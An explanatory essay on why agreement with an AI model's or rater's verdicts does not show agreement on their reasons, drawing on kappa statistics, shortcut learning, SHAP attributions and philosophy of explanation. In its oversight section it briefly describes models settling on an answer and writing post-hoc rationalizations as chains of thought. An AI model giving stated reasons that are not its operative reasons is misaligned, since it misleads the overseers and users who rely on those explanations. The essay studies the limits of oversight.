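# Same verdict, different reasons: when agreement with an AI model's outputs does not show agreement on their grounds

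## What does it mean to reach the same verdict for different reasons?

Two people, two computer programs, or a person and a program can reach the same verdict on different grounds. A verdict is the final output being compared, such as a label, a score, or a choice. The difference in grounds matters in artificial intelligence because much of the evidence that a system works as its makers intend comes from its verdicts. Testers count how often the system's verdicts match those of people or of another system, and they often take a high count as a sign that both reach their verdicts in the same way.

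Two reviewers screen the same 100 advertisements. One rejects any ad longer than 100 characters, and the other rejects any ad that contains a hashtag. Neither looks at anything else. Hashtags take up characters, so in this batch the two faults nearly always occur together.

| Kind of ad | Number | First reviewer (length) | Second reviewer (hashtags) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too long, with hashtags | 48 | reject | reject |
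| Neither fault | 48 | accept | accept |
| Too long only | 2 | reject | accept |
| Hashtags only | 2 | accept | reject |

The two reviewers agree on 96 of 100 ads, even though each applies a different rule. A manager who saw only their verdicts would probably blame the four disagreements on carelessness.

Raw agreement has a known weakness, which is that two raters who guess will also agree some of the time. The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula as

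κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the proportion of cases on which the raters agree and p_e is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. To find p_e, imagine that each reviewer tosses a weighted coin that comes up "reject" as often as that reviewer really rejects. Both reviewers reject 50 ads of the 100. Two such coins would both say "reject" on a quarter of the ads (0.5 × 0.5) and both say "accept" on another quarter, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.96 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.92. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to read in terms of disagreement, and on that reading the reviewers disagree 0.08 times as often as the coins would. A widely used scale due to Landis and Koch counts anything from 0.81 upwards as "almost perfect", although *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, concedes that its bands are arbitrary.

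Kappa corrects for agreement that comes merely from both parties saying "accept" nearly all the time. Suppose the next batch has 96 ads with neither fault, two whose only fault is length and two whose only fault is hashtags. The reviewers again agree on 96, but each now accepts 98 ads out of 100. Two coins weighted that way would agree slightly more often than the reviewers do, so kappa falls to about −0.02. In the first batch, the reviewers agree instead because the long ads also have hashtags, and kappa is as high as it would be if they shared a rule.

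Researchers can also ask raters about the grounds for a verdict and score agreement on those grounds separately. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) compared the judgments of native speakers and an AI inspector on answers to mathematics problems. Kappa between the two was 0.932 on whether the answers were correct, but 0.093 on whether the wrong answers showed one particular kind of failure. Most of that gap closed once the inspector received the same instructions as the native speakers.

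### Operative, stated and good reasons

"The reviewer's reason" can mean several things. One is the operative reason, the consideration or feature that actually led to the verdict. This was length for the first reviewer and hashtags for the second.

A stated reason is the consideration a reviewer cites, whether or not it was operative. Suppose both reviewers always write "too long" in the comment box on the rejection form, the second because he or she knows that clients dislike long copy. On 48 ads, their verdicts and stated reasons match, but they still have no operative reason in common. The comment is true of those 48 ads. It is false of the two ads that have hashtags but are not too long, so anyone who counts the characters in those two can tell that length was not the second reviewer's operative reason.

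A good reason is a consideration that supports the verdict, whether or not anyone relied on it. If the client's brief limits ads to 100 characters and doesn't mention hashtags, excess length is a good reason to reject an ad, but a hashtag isn't. The second reviewer, who rejects ads for their hashtags, then correctly rejects 48 ads, but for an irrelevant reason. If the brief instead banned hashtags and set no length limit, the first reviewer would be rejecting the right ads for an irrelevant reason. Whether a reason is good therefore depends on the task, and a change of brief can make a bad reason good even if the reviewer does nothing differently.

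Philosophers of action make nearly the same distinctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. (T. M. Scanlon calls the latter "operative reasons", as *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons* points out.) The encyclopedia's example is a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it and may also be the minister's own reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Presumably she would cite obesity in public, and what she said about it would be correct.

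The encyclopedia also sets apart reasons that merely explain an action. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. She has not, so what explains the killing is the fact that he believes it. A reviewer who miscounts, and rejects an ad of 98 characters as too long, is in a similar position. With a computer program the line between what motivates and what explains is hard to draw, since it is unclear whether a program considers anything at all. "Operative reason", when the word applies to a program, therefore covers whatever feature in fact led to the output, and carries no claim that the program deliberates. (What "led to" means is a question about causes, and a difficult one.)

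Kant gives the classic example of right conduct from a motive other than duty in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A merchant charges everyone the same fixed price, so that a child buys as cheaply as anyone else. Kant says this honest treatment is not enough to make us believe that the merchant acts from duty and principles of honesty, because his own advantage required the fixed price. Velleman retells the case with two shopkeepers. One gives correct change to attract more customers. The other would prefer to shortchange people and refrains solely because it is forbidden. Both give correct change, but for Kant only the second shopkeeper's act has moral worth.

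In Kant's version, the prudent merchant keeps his fixed price "where there is much commercial traffic". In a busy market, word of a cheated child would presumably get round. Where trade is thin, self-interest might no longer require the honest price, while duty still would. Kant is concerned with what the agent deserves and does not pursue the point, but his example already contains a condition under which the two motives could lead to different actions.

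Two agents can also act on the same consideration but care about it for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who runs into a burning house because a trapped child needs help to escape, but who cares about this only for the sake of the reward. This person acts on the right consideration out of the wrong concern. Two reviewers who both reject ads for length might differ in the same way, one because the client set a limit and the other because short ads are quicker to check. Their verdicts will match on every ad until the client raises the limit. So anyone who claims that two systems share a reason needs to specify which of the underlying reasons they also share.

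With AI systems, the difference matters for more practical reasons than it did for Kant. Two systems that agree for different reasons may disagree on new cases, as the reviewers would if advertisers stopped using hashtags but kept writing too much. And a person who is given a reason for a verdict is entitled to rely on it only if the verdict was actually based on it. An advertiser who hears "too long" from the second reviewer, shortens the copy and leaves the hashtags in will be rejected again.

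### Where agreement stands in for shared reasons

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the training makes attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely. In training on outcomes, the reward depends on the final answer and not on how the model reached it.

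The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model largely in this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the developers of the first version, R1-Zero, wrote rules that checked the final answers to mathematics problems and ran the model's computer code against prepared test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, required the model to put its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, between two markers before the answer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) reports that the model's responses grew longer and its final answers improved as training went on. The developers chose not to use a second neural network to score answers or working, because they had found that models learn to exploit the flaws of such scorers in large-scale training. As a result, a sound derivation and a lucky guess earn the same reward if both end in the right answer and keep to the format.

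People draw conclusions about reasons from agreement on answers in three main settings.

The first is oversight, the work of checking what AI systems do. Much of this work now falls to judge models, which are language models that grade, compare or check the outputs of other models. According to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), many studies treat the judge as one more annotator and measure its agreement with human annotators, using statistics such as simple percentage agreement or Cohen's kappa. If agreement is high, the judge replaces the human annotators. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, kappa between judge and experts was 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84 on three kinds of score, each within the range that pairs of experts reached among themselves, and the researchers took this to support using the judges at scale. Such agreement is a reasonable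 basis for predicting the labels experts would give to similar material, but it does not show whether the judges look at what the experts look at. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case like that of the two reviewers. Two OpenAI models both preferred the set of ads that a human expert preferred, but o3 cited the character limit that the rival set broke, while o3-mini cited emoji and a heading with the claim "Under 100 Characters".

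Overseers also compare a model's behaviour with what they intend. For example, a developer who wants a model to refuse requests for help with a crime might test it on several hundred such requests and find that it refuses them all. The model may refuse because the requests are harmful, because they contain certain words, or because they resemble requests it was trained to refuse. All of these reasons would produce the same refusals in the test.

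Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to get the abilities of a large, expensive model into a smaller, cheaper one. They compare the two models, usually on inputs the student did not see in training, and may infer from a close match that the student has learned the teacher's way of solving the task, including whatever made the teacher trustworthy. That inference could be wrong, as the example of the reviewers shows. Suppose a newcomer learns the job from the first reviewer's 100 decisions without being told the rule behind them. If the newcomer learns the hashtag rule instead, they will reproduce 96 of the decisions, and only four ads in the batch could have corrected the mistake. If the training material includes the teacher's chains of thought, the student learns to produce similar ones, and then its stated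 reasons may match the teacher's as well.

In explanation generation, the comparison falls within a single system. A model gives an answer with an explanation, or a second program supplies the explanation afterwards, and the question is whether the stated reason is the one that produced the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation is accurate about the model, as opposed to merely plausible to a reader. Readers are usually misled by agreement between the explanation and the answer. The explanation supports the answer, the answer is right, and the reader, who might have given the same explanation, concludes that this is why the model answered as it did. The second reviewer's comment "too long" would look like the real reason in this way on 48 ads out of 50. A chain of thought makes the conclusion more tempting because it comes before the answer and looks like the process that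 produced it. Sometimes it may be that process. But a model can also settle on an answer early and write the steps to fit, a pattern that Wang and colleagues describe in judge models as "post-hoc rationalization", and the steps would still appear before the answer.

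## Why does agreement on outputs not show agreement on reasons?

Two systems that have agreed so far for different reasons would often disagree on other inputs, and a tester who tried those inputs would discover the difference. But two systems could also give the same verdict on every possible input and differ only in the steps they take to reach it. In that case, comparing their verdicts could not reveal the difference.

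### Agreement on the cases examined

The reviewer who goes by length and the reviewer who goes by hashtags agreed on 96 ads out of 100 because long ads nearly always had hashtags. Suppose the next 100 ads include 25 with both faults, 25 with neither, 25 with only the length fault and 25 with only the hashtag fault. The reviewers agree on the 50 ads with both faults or neither, and disagree on the other 50. Each still rejects 50 ads, so agreement by chance is still 0.5, and kappa is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. If every ad had exactly one fault, half length and half hashtags, the reviewers would never agree and kappa would be −1.

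Kappa fell from 0.92 to 0 because the ads changed, not because either reviewer started guessing. Both still apply the same rules without error. An agreement score describes two raters on a particular population of cases, and it can be a poor guide to how they will do on another. A bigger sample from the old population wouldn't help much. The reviewers would agree on 9,600 of 10,000 ads with the original proportions, and on all 10,000 if no ad had only one fault.

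Machine learning researchers call a feature a shortcut if it goes along with the right answer in the training data but isn't what the task is about. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, built a shortcut into a task with handwritten digits. Each image shows three digits, one of which is a pointer. The pointer selects the left digit if it is below 5 and the right digit otherwise. The correct label is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more, and 0 otherwise. The digits range in colour from green to red, and in the training images small digits are close to green and large ones close to red. A network could get every label right from the colours, without recognising a single digit.

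The researchers trained ordinary image networks on up to 60,000 of these images, and the networks made no errors on new images of the same sort. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks were wrong on 26% of the edits, the same error rate as a rule based only on colour, because they had learned the colours. When the researchers gave one training digit in ten a random colour, so that colour did not always match size, the error rate on edits fell to 3% with enough data.

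A developer who chose between such networks by accuracy would have picked one that relied on colour. In a second group, which the researchers designed to reveal what each network relied on, the networks trained on perfectly matched colours relied on colour and averaged 100.0% on unedited images, while those trained with looser matches averaged 99.5% and 98.7%.

Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that more data of the same kind cannot solve the problem. Suppose two rules both fit the data perfectly but give different answers on a share *d* of the edited inputs. A learner who has seen only the data settles on a rule that differs from the first on a share *a* of the edited inputs and from the second on a share *b*. Wherever the two rules disagree, the learner's rule must disagree with at least one of them, so *a* + *b* is at least *d*, and at least one of *a* and *b* is at least *d*/2. The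 length rule and the hashtag rule disagree on half of the evenly mixed ads. So if someone has seen only ads with both faults or neither, however many, any guess about how a reviewer works will be wrong on at least a quarter of the mixed ads for at least one of the two reviewers.

Training can usually produce many models that perform about equally well, even when nobody has planted a shortcut. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. These models can disagree on individual cases. Two models that are each right 82% of the time on a yes-or-no question can disagree on up to 36% of all cases, because they may err on different ones.

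*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which the true rule is known. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a formula with four features, trained five kinds of model that all had low error, and calculated how many points each model attributed to each feature. For length of credit history, the models' figures ranged from 27.7 to 35.4 points, while the true figure was 31.25. Two of the models also ranked missed payments and credit use in the wrong order. Li blames underspecification, meaning that the data do not determine a single model. I think the ranking errors matter little, since the formula gives those two features almost equal weight (24 and 25 points) and all five models ranked the two most important features correctly.

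### Same label, different attributions

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests on a larger scale whether models that agree also give weight to the same features. It relies mainly on SHAP, a popular method that gives each feature a number for how far it moved the output from the model's average output. SHAP compares the model's expected output when the feature's value is known and when it is not, then averages the difference over the possible combinations of other known features.

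The length reviewer rejects half of the evenly mixed ads. Learning that an ad is too long raises the chance of rejection from 0.5 to 1, and learning whether it has hashtags makes no difference. For an ad with both faults, SHAP therefore gives 0.5 to length and 0 to hashtags. For the hashtag reviewer it gives the reverse, although both reviewers reject the ad.

Thackshanaramana trained five models on each of 24 datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other fields. Four of the models were built from decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. All five gave the same label on an average of 68.3% of test cases. For those cases, the study compared how each pair of models ranked the features, making 93,510 comparisons in total. The rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) was below 0.5, the study's main threshold for substantial disagreement,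 in 35.4% of comparisons, and below a stricter threshold of 0.3 in 18.0%. In data on criminal defendants, one of the tree models and logistic regression rated the same people high-risk, but the tree model gave the most weight to prior convictions and logistic regression gave the most to age.

Thackshanaramana argues that the kind of model is the main cause. Trees, unlike linear models, can represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Two tree models had an average correlation of 0.676, compared with 0.415 for a tree model and logistic regression. Some of this difference may come from the measurement, because the study used one version of SHAP for trees and another for logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana used LIME instead on five of the datasets, the difference shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The preprint's explanation is that LIME approximates every model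 with a linear one near the case in question.

Neural networks are also a problem for the theory. Pairs of them fell below the threshold in 34.4% of comparisons, compared with 10.0% for pairs of tree models, and Thackshanaramana counts this as a limitation. The preprint relies most on an experiment in which copies of a tree model, trained with different random seeds, had a correlation of exactly 1. But the program used to train them does no random sampling at its default settings, so the copies were probably identical.

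The meaning of "agree" also matters. Thackshanaramana defines two models as prediction-equivalent if they give the same label to every case in a dataset. The five models in the experiment met this standard only after the study excluded the cases on which any of them disagreed, nearly a third of the total. But SHAP values depend on a model's outputs over the whole range of inputs. One of the preprint's proofs relies on this: two models with the same output for every input would have the same SHAP values. SHAP can separate the two reviewers on an ad with both faults only because it also uses their verdicts on ads with one fault, where they differ.

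So unless the measurement was wrong, models with different attributions also had different outputs for some inputs, in the score if not in the label. The study is good evidence that models which agree on one case often work differently on others, and that this can change the explanation a person receives. It provides no evidence about models that agree on every input.

### Agreement on every possible input

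Suppose two reviewers both reject ads of more than 100 characters. One counts the characters, while the other deletes the first 100 and checks whether anything is left. They will agree on every possible ad. Both base their verdicts on length, so in that sense they share a reason, but they reach them by different steps.

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two systems of English grammar, one old-fashioned and based on Latin, the other streamlined. They are "extensionally equivalent", meaning that they allow exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the old system and boys at another learn it by the new one, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the behaviour of all the boys, in that they describe it correctly, but each system guides only half of them. Quine treats guiding as a matter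 of cause and effect, and holds that a rule can guide only someone who knows it and can state it.

If a rule guides only people who can state it, no grammar guides native speakers, who mostly can't state the rules. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers nevertheless have one particular grammar implicitly in mind. Quine asked what evidence could show which one. Speakers' judgments about which sentences are well formed can't show this, because equivalent grammars predict the same judgments. Saying that any alternative grammar would be hopelessly complicated doesn't help either. Linguists could then just pick the simplest grammar that fits, and the claim about what speakers have in mind would add nothing.

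Suppose one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. A linguist could ask native speakers which division is right, but Quine objects that the linguist doesn't yet understand the question, because the linguist is still trying to find out what makes one division the real one. He allows that speakers' other dispositions might settle the matter, such as which transformations of a sentence they accept.

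Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, point out that Quine's challenge could be to explain how there could ever be evidence for one of two equivalent grammars over the other, or to show that we actually have some. The first is easy, because we can imagine a world where people write down their grammar under hypnosis. Johnson and Lepore think Quine meant the second, which is harder.

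Gareth Evans offered a reply in 1981, using a toy language of 100 sentences, each joining one of ten names to one of ten predicates. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog post about the debate, describes three sets of rules that give the same meanings to all 100 sentences. The sets differ in what would happen if a speaker lost or revised a rule.

| Rules | Contents | Effect of losing one rule | Changes needed to revise how names and predicates combine |
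|---|---|---|---|
| List | 100 separate sentence meanings | One sentence lost | 100 |
| Shared combining rule | 10 names, 10 predicates, 1 rule for combining them | Ten sentences lost if the rule is for a name or predicate, all 100 if it is the combining rule | 1 |
| Combining rule built into predicates | 10 names, 10 predicates that each include how to combine with a name | Ten sentences lost | 10 |

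Evans looked for evidence in how people acquire and lose a language. If someone hears a new name in one or two sentences and at once understands it with every predicate they know, they are probably not working from a list. The same is true of someone who, after a brain injury, can no longer understand any of the ten sentences containing a certain name but still understands all the others. For Evans, a speaker has a rule if some state of the speaker causes the pattern of understanding that the rule describes. In 1987, Martin Davies added evidence from revision. As the last column of the table suggests, such evidence can distinguish a shared combining rule from one built into every predicate, even though speakers of both kinds would learn and forget names in the same way.

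The reply loosens Quine's idea of guidance. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, a common argument holds that people follow a rule only if it helps cause their behaviour, and that it can do so only if they know it or somehow have it in mind. Evans kept the causal requirement but accepted that speakers don't know the rules in the ordinary sense. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that what Evans describes isn't knowledge at all, since it plays no part in how speakers justify anything. Even if that is right, speakers with different rules would still differ in what causes them to understand a sentence.

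Davies himself showed that the patterns can mislead. He imagined a speaker who has the list, but stores it in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that need nutrients to survive. If the supply fails along one row, the speaker loses all ten sentences with a particular name, just as if the speaker had lost a rule for that name. Davies replied that this failure has nothing to do with the information in the cells, whereas revision responds to information. According to the blog post, this may not be enough, because someone might come up with a similar story about revision. Johnson and Lepore report a more general objection from Crispin Wright, that the same evidence can fit a different set of rules if one adds suitable assumptions about the underlying machinery. These objections show that the evidence isn't conclusive. But without independent reason to believe in the nutrient supply, a speaker who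 loses sentences name by name is still more likely to have a rule for each name than a list.

With artificial networks, researchers can also change internal states directly. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks containing a unit that registers the pointer digit but doesn't influence which of the other digits the network selects. They compared these networks with causal models in which that unit controls the selection. For image edits up to a set size, the causal models that testing hadn't ruled out predicted the networks' outputs to within a small tolerance. But when the researchers set the unit's value directly, the output didn't change as those models implied, because another part of the network controlled the selection.

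### From observed verdicts to causes

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a general result about how much we can learn about causes from observation. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers questions such as how often a reviewer rejects ads with hashtags. Doing covers questions about interventions, such as whether the reviewer would still reject an ad if someone replaced its hashtags with ordinary words of the same length. Imagining covers questions about how an actual case could have gone differently, such as whether a rejected ad would have passed without its hashtags.

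They prove that, for almost all systems of causes, information at one of these levels is not enough to answer every question at the levels above it. So even an unlimited record of what happened generally doesn't determine what an intervention would do.

In a simple case, the log contains only ads with both faults or neither, so it fits both reviewers' rules even though the rules give opposite answers about replacing the hashtags. But the problem can remain even if the log contains every combination of faults. Suppose an agency writes long ads full of spelling mistakes, and a reviewer rejects them for the spelling, which the log doesn't record. Long ads will then have a high rejection rate, even though shortening them wouldn't change the verdict.

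Observations can answer some questions about interventions if one already knows something about the causes. Bareinboim and colleagues show how a diagram of which variables affect which others is sometimes enough. A manager who knew that the reviewers look only at length and hashtags could work out both of their rules from the evenly mixed log. People who test AI systems can often go further and submit their own inputs, including ones that would never come up in practice. But they could not learn from even a complete set of verdicts what they would find if they interrupted the process halfway, when the reviewer who counts characters would have a number and the one who deletes them would have part of an ad.

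## What makes something the reason for a verdict?

A reviewer may know that an ad breaks the client's limit and still reject it only for its hashtags. The American philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in a 1963 essay, collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), that people can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. When we say that someone acted *because* of a reason, we claim more than that they had it. Davidson argued that this extra claim is about causes.

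Davidson describes a reason as a pair of mental states, a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A reviewer who wants to enforce the client's limit and believes that the ad exceeds it has such a reason to reject it. The same reviewer may also want to keep hashtags out of the client's ads and notice that this one has two. Either reason would justify the rejection from the reviewer's point of view, so showing that a reason justifies the rejection doesn't show that the reviewer acted on it.

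According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers in 1963 were convinced that reasons could not cause anything, and Davidson did the most to overturn that consensus. Some of his opponents held that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. For instance, we understand a driver's arm movement once we see it as signalling. Davidson replies that a driver may be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal, know how to do it, and still raise his arm for a different reason, such as to wave to a friend. Calling the movement a signal assumes the link between reason and action that needed explaining.

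Davidson's argument challenges those who deny the causal view, without proving that the link is causal. We understand cause and effect as well as any other pattern of explanation, so anyone who thinks that reasons explain in some other way should say how.

But causing a verdict may not be enough to make something the reason for it. Suppose an ad is so long that it startles the reviewer, whose hand slips and presses "reject". The length caused the rejection, but it wasn't the reviewer's reason. In 1963 Davidson hoped to find sufficient conditions for acting intentionally, but he later concluded that nobody could state them without using the notion of intention itself. The difficulty is less pressing for a computer program. If it is unclear whether a program considers anything, it is also unclear what would separate its slips from its considered rejections, and the question people can investigate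 is what caused the verdict.

Davidson also came to distinguish how strongly a reason influences someone from how good they think it is. A reviewer might sincerely rank length as the more serious fault and still reject ads mainly for their hashtags. Asking reviewers to rank the faults would then reveal their opinions about ads, but perhaps little about what causes their verdicts.

### Why this verdict rather than that one?

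A verdict has too many causes for all of them to be reasons for it. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, lists some causes of a car crash: an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner. The crash's causal history also includes the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Similarly, the rejection of an ad depends on the agency having sent it and the reviewer having come to work. Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. Which information is worth giving depends on what the listener wants to know.

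A listener can clarify a why-question by naming an alternative. In the question "why this rather than that?", philosophers call "this" the fact and "that" the foil. *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation* (Gijsbers, 2017) retells the story of the bank robber Willy Sutton. When a priest asked why he robbed banks, Sutton said that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leading an honest life.

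Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, thought that every why-question has a foil, an alternative to the fact being explained, even if the speaker leaves it out. Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, quotes his formula: "Why (is it the case that) P in contrast to (other members of) X". P is the fact, and X is a set of alternatives called the contrast class. If the question is why Adam ate the apple, the alternatives may be that he threw it away, that he ate another fruit, or that Satan ate it. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than threw it away, but not why he ate it rather than another fruit. It explains why Adam rather than Satan ate it only if Satan wasn't hungry.

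Lewis proposes that the foil picks out part of the causal history by excluding whatever would also have been in the foil's history. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped cause the visit, but it would have helped cause a visit to Oxford too.

In *Making a Difference*, Lipton shows that Lewis's test is too weak. Suppose that Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going to Monash, and it wouldn't have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it would pass the test. But it wouldn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford, because both universities had invited him.

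Peter Lipton's alternative is a difference condition: to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of Q's not happening. Monash's invitation meets this condition unless Oxford sent one too. Lipton modelled the condition on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it does not and looks for the cause among the differences. Suppose the reviewer who goes by length rejects a 130-character ad and accepts an 80-character one, both with hashtags. Excess length explains why the reviewer rejected the first ad rather than the second. Hashtags don't, because both ads have them.

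Lipton admits that the condition is incomplete. He doesn't define "corresponding", though Cambridge's failure to invite Lewis is clearly irrelevant to the choice between Monash and Oxford. He also doesn't settle what to say when two cases differ in several causes at once, some of which may work against each other. And sometimes there is no second case to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there was only one thermometer. Lipton suggests that comparing two cases is usually a substitute for an experiment nobody can perform, which would compare a single case with how it would have been if the effect had not occurred. With a computer program, a tester can come close to that experiment by submitting the same ad again with one thing changed.

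The foil matters more when there are more than two possible verdicts. Suppose reviewers can also return an ad for revision, and two new reviewers, Ana and Ben, both approve any ad within the length limit. Ana returns an overlong ad if it arrives before the deadline and rejects it if it arrives later. Ben ignores deadlines. He returns each agency's first overlong ad and rejects any later overlong ones.

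An agency that has broken the length limit before sends a 130-character ad after the deadline, and both reviewers reject it. Its length is why both rejected it rather than approved it, since both would have approved a shorter ad. But length can't be why they rejected it rather than returned it, since both return only ads that are too long. Their reasons for that choice differed: Ana rejected it because it was late, and Ben because the agency had broken the limit before.

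So whether two reviewers have the same reason for a verdict can depend on the foil. If a manager shortened some ads and Ana and Ben both changed their verdicts to "approve", the manager would have good evidence that they share one reason, but would have learned nothing about how they choose between the other two verdicts. The agency might care about that choice, since only one of those verdicts lets it try again.

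A foil also helps people who want to change the outcome. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also make the car run, and removing one of those might stop the engine. The owner therefore needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, an advertiser with a rejected ad needs to know why it was rejected rather than approved, since not submitting the ad would avoid rejection without getting it approved.

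### Is the contrast essential?

Some philosophers think that the foil, the Q in "why P rather than Q", adds nothing fundamental, and Gijsbers describes several ways of removing it. Dennis Temple holds that to explain why P rather than Q is to explain why P happened and why Q did not. David-Hillel Ruben originally held that one must explain why P happened and why it "eclipsed" Q or, roughly, prevented it from happening. For Ruben, asking why something occurred "rather than not" is a "tedious pleonasm" for asking why it occurred.

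Ruben's proposal fits verdicts on a single ad fairly well, because approving an ad rules out rejecting it. It works less well where the fact and the foil are compatible. For example, paresis is a late complication of syphilis, and the fact that only Smith had untreated syphilis can explain why he got paresis and Jones didn't. But Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it too. Ruben later allowed connections between the fact and the foil other than eclipsing. Gijsbers sets such examples aside, arguing that comparing two people differs from comparing what happened to one person with what might have happened.

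Another of Lipton's arguments also applies to verdicts. He went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, since it doesn't explain why he went out at all. The contrast is therefore easier to explain than the plain fact that he saw *Jumpers*, which would be impossible if every contrastive explanation contained an explanation of the plain fact.

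This argument doesn't refute Christopher Hitchcock's version. He takes the question to be why P happened, given that either P or Q did. Given that Lipton saw one of the two plays, his preference may be enough to explain which one he saw. Likewise, given that Ana either returned the ad or rejected it, we already know that it was too long, and we only have to explain why she didn't return it. But Shan doubts that an explanation that assumes either P or Q happened is still non-contrastive.

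Van Fraassen's view also faces objections from cases that seem to involve no contrast. Someone who sees copper burning with a green flame may want to know why the flame is green, with no other colour in mind. Defenders of the view can reply that the foil is the flame's not being green, but any fact has a foil of this kind, and it excludes nothing.

Gijsbers proposes a way to reconcile the two sides, in which a full explanation lists everything that made a difference to the event and a contrastive explanation is the part of that list that bears on one foil. Nobody ever gives a full explanation. In Gijsbers's example, a colleague falls past an office window, and the causes might include his despair, his distrust of doctors, the country's strict gun laws and the fact that no benevolent angels exist to catch him. Since both sides can accept this account, Gijsbers concludes that they disagree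 only about what should be called an explanation.

Shan is less satisfied, because if nobody can give a full explanation, there seem to be no actual cases on one side of the distinction. Real questions also often involve several contrasts at once, such as why the colleague's attitude to doctors, rather than some other attitude, led him to fall rather than stay inside. Shan suggests that philosophers may need a different theory of why explanations are always partial, one that doesn't rely on contrasts.

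The dispute over foils matters little for comparing reviewers. Someone who rejects foils can say that the full explanations of Ana's and Ben's verdicts both include length, and that one also includes lateness and the other includes the agency's record. Naming the foil is a shorter way to specify which part of those explanations is under discussion.

### Causes and interventions

Lewis and Lipton rely on a notion of cause, and a manager who wants to find out what causes a reviewer's verdicts needs a version of it that can guide a test. James Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) provides one. On his theory, an explanation must let us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

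His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. At a distance r from the wire, the field has the strength

E = λ / (2π ε₀ r)

where λ is the charge on each unit of length and ε₀ is a constant. From the formula one can work out that doubling the charge would double the field, and that doubling the distance would halve it. One can also see what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. An explanation that cites something irrelevant fails this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. He wouldn't have become pregnant without the pills either, so they explain nothing.

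Not every "what if" will do. A storm often follows a fall in the barometer reading, but nobody can prevent the storm by turning the needle, because falling air pressure causes both. Woodward therefore asks what would happen under an intervention, which is a change made to one variable from outside. Suppose we want to know whether a variable X causes Y. Woodward's conditions for an intervention on X come to this:

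1. The change in X is entirely due to the intervention.
2. The intervention affects Y, if at all, only by way of X.
3. The intervention is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those that lie on the route through X.

These conditions are easy to break when editing ads. The quickest way to shorten an ad is to delete its hashtags, but if the reviewer then accepts it, the cause may have been the shorter text or the missing hashtags. An editor has to cut ordinary words to intervene on length alone, and replace hashtags with ordinary words of the same length to intervene on hashtags alone. The third condition fails if the editor submits the shortened ads on Fridays, when the reviewer is in a better mood, and the long ones on Mondays.

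Woodward defines an intervention in causal terms, so he accepts that the definition can't explain causation to someone who has no concept of it. This circularity doesn't spoil a test, because a tester can know that an edit changed only the length without already knowing whether length affects the verdict. The tester does need some causal knowledge, such as whether the reviewer's moods depend on the day of the week.

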